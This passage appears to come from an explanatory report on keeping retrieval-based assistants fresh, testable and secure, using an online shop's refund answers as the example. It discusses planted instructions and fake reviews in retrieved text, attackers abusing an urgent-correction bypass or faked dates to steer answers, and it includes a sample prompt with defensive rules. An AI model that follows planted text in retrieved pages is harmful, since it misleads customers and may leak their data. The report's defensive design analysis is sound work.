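Live search often relies on stored pages that may be out of date. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed web pages they controlled and asked AI services about them before and after the change. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. All three had stored pages they fetched for earlier questions, including other customers' questions, and largely ignored the sites' instructions on how long to reuse a copy. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60 per cent of its follow-up answers were outdated.

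The researchers also asked about public pages showing a number that only rises, such as the length of a blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven. An index that the shop refreshes every hour can therefore be more current than some live search. However, the researchers gave each service the address of a page. News sites usually publish a new article at a new address, so no service has an old copy of it, and the delay for breaking news may be shorter.

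Stored copies make testing and security harder too. A developer who corrects a page and repeats a test may get the old page again. Planted text can presumably keep reaching customers after the site has removed it.

Some providers use older pages on purpose. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a stored index of the web by default. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, the stored index reduces exposure to planted instructions, although developers should still treat the results as untrusted. *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a middle setting, in which queries are live but the agent can open only pages that the server approves.

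ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode also limits browsing to stored pages, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that results may be missing or stale. Stored pages can still contain planted instructions, so the mode protects data mainly by limiting outgoing requests. Users can switch it off for a single chat, which then loses the protection. They will be most tempted to do so when the stored pages are too old for their question. OpenAI's documentation for the two products gives no figures for how many attacks stored pages prevent or how much older the results are.

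### What a hold costs

An operator who refreshes an index can hold new documents back for d days while someone checks them. The copy in the index is then current only if the source has not changed since d days before the last refresh. For a document that changes λ times a day on average, this multiplies the freshness fraction from the earlier formula by e^(−λd):

F = e^(−λd) · (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

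With one change every 30 days and a daily refresh, F is 0.984 without a hold. A two-day hold multiplies F by e^(−2/30), or 0.936, which lowers it to 0.920 and raises the outdated share from 1.6 to 8 per cent.

| Hold | One document outdated | At least one of five outdated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 8% |
| Four hours | 2.2% | 10% |
| One day | 4.9% | 22% |
| Two days | 8.0% | 34% |
| Seven days | 22% | 71% |

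Refreshing more often hardly helps, because the hold causes most of the delay. With a two-day hold, refreshing hourly instead of daily reduces the outdated share only from 8 to 6.5 per cent.

Whether the hold is worth this depends on who writes the documents and on what the new ones replace. Suppose that 50 customers a day ask about refunds. A two-day hold on an honest change to the returns page then causes 100 outdated answers. Suppose also that a planted change would cause 500 false answers before anyone noticed it, and that the check catches 80 per cent of planted changes. If p is the share of changes that are planted, the hold prevents more wrong answers than it causes when

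0.8 × 500 × p > 100 × (1 − p)

This requires more than 20 per cent of the edits to the returns page (p) to be hostile, which is hard to imagine in any shop.

The result is very different for customers' reviews, because a new review rarely makes older text wrong. Holding ten genuine reviews might cause one outdated answer in total. If the other figures stay the same, the hold is worthwhile when more than about one review in 4,000 is planted. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. A long hold makes sense for text from strangers that adds to the corpus, and much less sense for the shop's own corrections.

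### Evidence on delays

No published study seems to have measured how much a review delay harms the users of a retrieval system. The figures above are calculations, and the closest evidence comes from software and Wikipedia.

GitHub's tool Dependabot proposes updates to the third-party packages that programmers use. Since July 2025 it has offered a "cooldown", which delays each update so that others have time to discover malicious releases. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects by the end of April 2026. In the configurations that kept the feature, 64.3 per cent of the general delays were seven days. These figures show what programmers are willing to accept, but not whether the wait prevents attacks. The wait also creates a security risk, because updates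 fix known flaws and, according to *YUL* (2026), cooldowns leave outdated packages in use for days longer.

A programmer who waits to install a release benefits from other people installing or examining it in the meantime. A shop's software can also hold back a review, but nobody outside the shop examines it during the wait, so the delay achieves nothing unless the shop checks the review itself.

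Several Wikipedia editions hide newcomers' changes to an article from readers until a trusted editor approves them. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions and found this very effective at keeping poor edits from view. It had moderate effects at most on the number and quality of contributions, although it may have discouraged some people without accounts. A shop that checks reviews before indexing them might see similar effects, but its reviewers are customers rather than volunteers building an encyclopedia.

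### Letting urgent corrections through

Planned changes don't need to skip the hold. The shop can submit the 60-day rule on 29 May with a start date of 1 June, so the check is over before the rule applies. Only surprises need a bypass, such as a returns page where someone has typed "600 days".

The shop could let two named employees release a correction to an official page immediately and have it fully checked afterwards, but this bypass would become an attacker's best way in. Someone who takes over those accounts, or convinces both employees that a false rule is an urgent correction, can change the assistant's answers within minutes. The software can limit how long the damage lasts by automatically withdrawing the correction unless a reviewer confirms it within two days.

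A safer bypass allows a page to be withdrawn immediately but holds its replacement until the check is over. Meanwhile, the assistant stops answering questions about refunds and refers customers to staff. Someone who abuses this bypass can prevent an answer but can't insert a false one. The software has to block the whole subject, though, because if it only deletes the page, the model may answer from a planted review.

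A fast route also helps only if somebody notices that a correction is urgent. Dependabot has a separate route for security fixes, which starts when someone publishes a warning about the flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Java packages and found that the median time from the release of a fix to its adoption was 73 days where there was evidence of this route, and 10 days where developers had configured Dependabot to propose every new version. The projects may differ in other ways, but an emergency route doesn't replace a regular one that works.

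### Rewarding recent dates

A system that favours recent documents gives an advantage to anyone who can publish a page or change its date. Models can favour recent documents without being told to. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance. They then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, giving the lowest-ranked one the newest date, and had the models rank them again. Passages moved by two to five places on average, and one moved by 95.

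In a second test, four open models chose between two equally relevant passages. Adding an old date to the preferred passage and a recent one to the other reversed up to 25 per cent of the choices. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones generally shifted less, so newer models may be less affected.

Adding a preference for recent dates to the ranking can lower a model's scores. Hu and colleagues re-ranked pages by similarity and date on their sets that included redated and false pages. This lowered the scores of all three models by 3 to 6 percentage points when web addresses were visible, but two of the three improved slightly when addresses were hidden. A preference for recent dates should help most when the only misleading pages are outdated ones, but even then every score fell, by up to 2 points.

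An operator can avoid the simplest form of this problem by using the stored hashes to date a page by when its text last changed, instead of trusting the date printed on it. A page with a new date and the same text then counts as old, although an attacker can get around this by also editing a sentence. It is safer to use dates only to choose between versions from the same source. A newer returns page then replaces an older one, but a review can't outrank either just because it is more recent.

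### Lists of approved sources

Restricting the sources keeps out text from unknown authors, but it also excludes good evidence. Einarsson and colleagues provide the best measurement of this loss. They tested an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. The same system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web, and five reviewers with a background in the subject judged a large share of the answers.

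The reviewers found that 91.5 per cent of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5 per cent of those from vetted articles. The difference overstates how much restricting sources reduces coverage, because nobody had updated the articles since 2013. Many of the questions concerned the 2026 debate about whether Iceland should resume membership talks, and a maintained collection would have covered more of them. When the vetted articles did contain an answer, its quality was no worse. Reviewers considered 87 per cent of those answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72 per cent of the web answers that addressed the question.

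Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35 per cent of the web answers and 6 per cent of the vetted ones. These figures aren't comparable, because reviewers could object to a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant, and to a vetted article only for being outdated. Most objections also rested on one reviewer's unconfirmed judgement. Still, a doubtful source would be hard to detect from the answer alone, since answers with one were about as well written and on topic as the rest.

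A list of trusted sites in the prompt was a much weaker restriction. In Einarsson and colleagues' web searches, adding the list raised the share of citations to listed sites only from 12 to 21 per cent. The search software has to enforce the restriction for it to be reliable. An enforced list would have removed about four in five of the sources the system cited, many of which may have been good, but the researchers didn't test how the answers would have changed. They also warn that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which matters more for a public service before a referendum than for a shop.

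### Freezing the documents

A frozen corpus makes tests repeatable, but the information in it goes out of date. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a test environment for research agents, uses collections such as a 2022 crawl of the web. Teams can compare their agents fairly on it, but they can't test how those agents answer questions about today's news.

Tests with live sources have the opposite problem, because their results can change between runs. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which presents a set of biomedical questions for agents, reran three models after five days with the randomness setting at zero. At least 77 of the 423 core questions changed between fail and pass, which the paper attributes to changes in live sources and to agents' erratic use of tools.

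Einarsson and colleagues were similarly surprised when their system, which had never cited Iceland's public broadcaster in 287 web answers, cited it 50 times in each version of a test a few days later. The test used the same model and questions but a different output format, so they couldn't tell whether the format or the date caused the change.

Saving the search results is a reasonable compromise. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark, limits its searches to pages from before 15 April 2026 and stores every response under a hash of the query and its settings. Later runs that use the stored responses get identical evidence. But a changed model may send a query that has no stored response. The software then has to search the live web, where the date limit keeps out new pages but can't restore deleted ones. *LongSearchEval* (2026) similarly distinguishes between recalculating its scores, which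 anyone can do from 1,600 saved runs, and rechecking the cited pages, which may have changed, moved or disappeared.

### Where the aims agree

Giving each document a date, a version and a named source helps with freshness, testability and security. If the returns page states which orders each refund period covers, the model can choose the right period, a tester knows which answer to expect on any date, and a reviewer can see what an edit changed. If the index records that a text came from a customer, the software can keep it out of answers about refunds. When someone discovers a planted review, the operator can find everything else from the same account and every answer that used the review.

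The index should store both the date each text was revised and the date the system collected it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) distinguishes these dates and notes that fetching an old revision later doesn't update its text. In the audit record of the refund complaint, the returns page dated from January 2025 and the snapshot from 31 May 2026. If the prompt had shown only the snapshot's date, a rule almost 17 months old would have looked three days old. A tester also needs the collection date, because it determines what information the system could have had when it answered.

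Of the live search services that Chen and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's developer interface showed when it had fetched a page, and none showed end users how old the copy was.

Keeping such records takes work, and false labels can be worse than none. The operator's software should label each document's source based on where it collected the document, because an attacker can easily write "official returns policy" at the top of a review.

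Holding back new documents can also serve both testing and security. If the shop runs its regression tests on them while someone checks them for planted text, the two delays overlap.

### Mixing fixed and retrieved text

An operator doesn't have to choose one design for everything. Rules that must not vary can be fixed text, and the software can retrieve the facts that change. For the shop, a mixed prompt might look like this:

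> You answer customers' questions for an online shop. Take refund periods only from the next paragraph. Treat reviews as customers' opinions.
>
> Refund period, from the shop's database on 20 June 2026: 60 days for items ordered on or after 1 June 2026, 30 days for items ordered earlier.
>
> From the help pages, snapshot of 19 June 2026: Refunds go to the original payment card, usually within five working days.
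>
> From customers' reviews: The jacket runs small, so order one size up.
>
> Question: How long do I have to send back a jacket, and should I swap it for a larger one?

The first paragraph is fixed, so a developer can review it once. The refund period comes from a database that only staff can edit, and it is current as soon as they change it. A tester can set the period to 45 days and check that the answer uses the new value. The help pages come from a reviewed snapshot, and the reviews come from an index with a hold.

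This works only for facts that someone has entered in a database, and most of what customers ask about will never be there. The prompt can also contain conflicting rules, for example if an old help page still gives 30 days for everything. The instruction in the first paragraph makes the model more likely to choose the right rule but can't guarantee it. The shop should therefore generate the refund period on its returns page from the same database, and keep other statements of the rule out of the index. A review that gives 180 days can still reach the prompt, so the security tests have to cover database facts and retrieved text together as well as separately.

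The system can send the question about the postal strike to live search in a separate call that has no access to the customer's orders. If a news page contains planted instructions, that call has no private data to leak, although a false report can still mislead the customer.

A system can also try vetted documents first and search the web only if they don't contain the answer. Nobody has measured how well this works, but the Icelandic figures allow a rough estimate. The system flagged its material as insufficient in 70 per cent of the answers from vetted articles, including some that reviewers accepted as answering the question. If each of those questions had gone to the web and 35 per cent of the web answers contained a doubtful source, about a quarter of all answers would have had one. That is better than 35 per cent, but most of the benefit of vetting is lost if the vetted collection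 is 13 years old.
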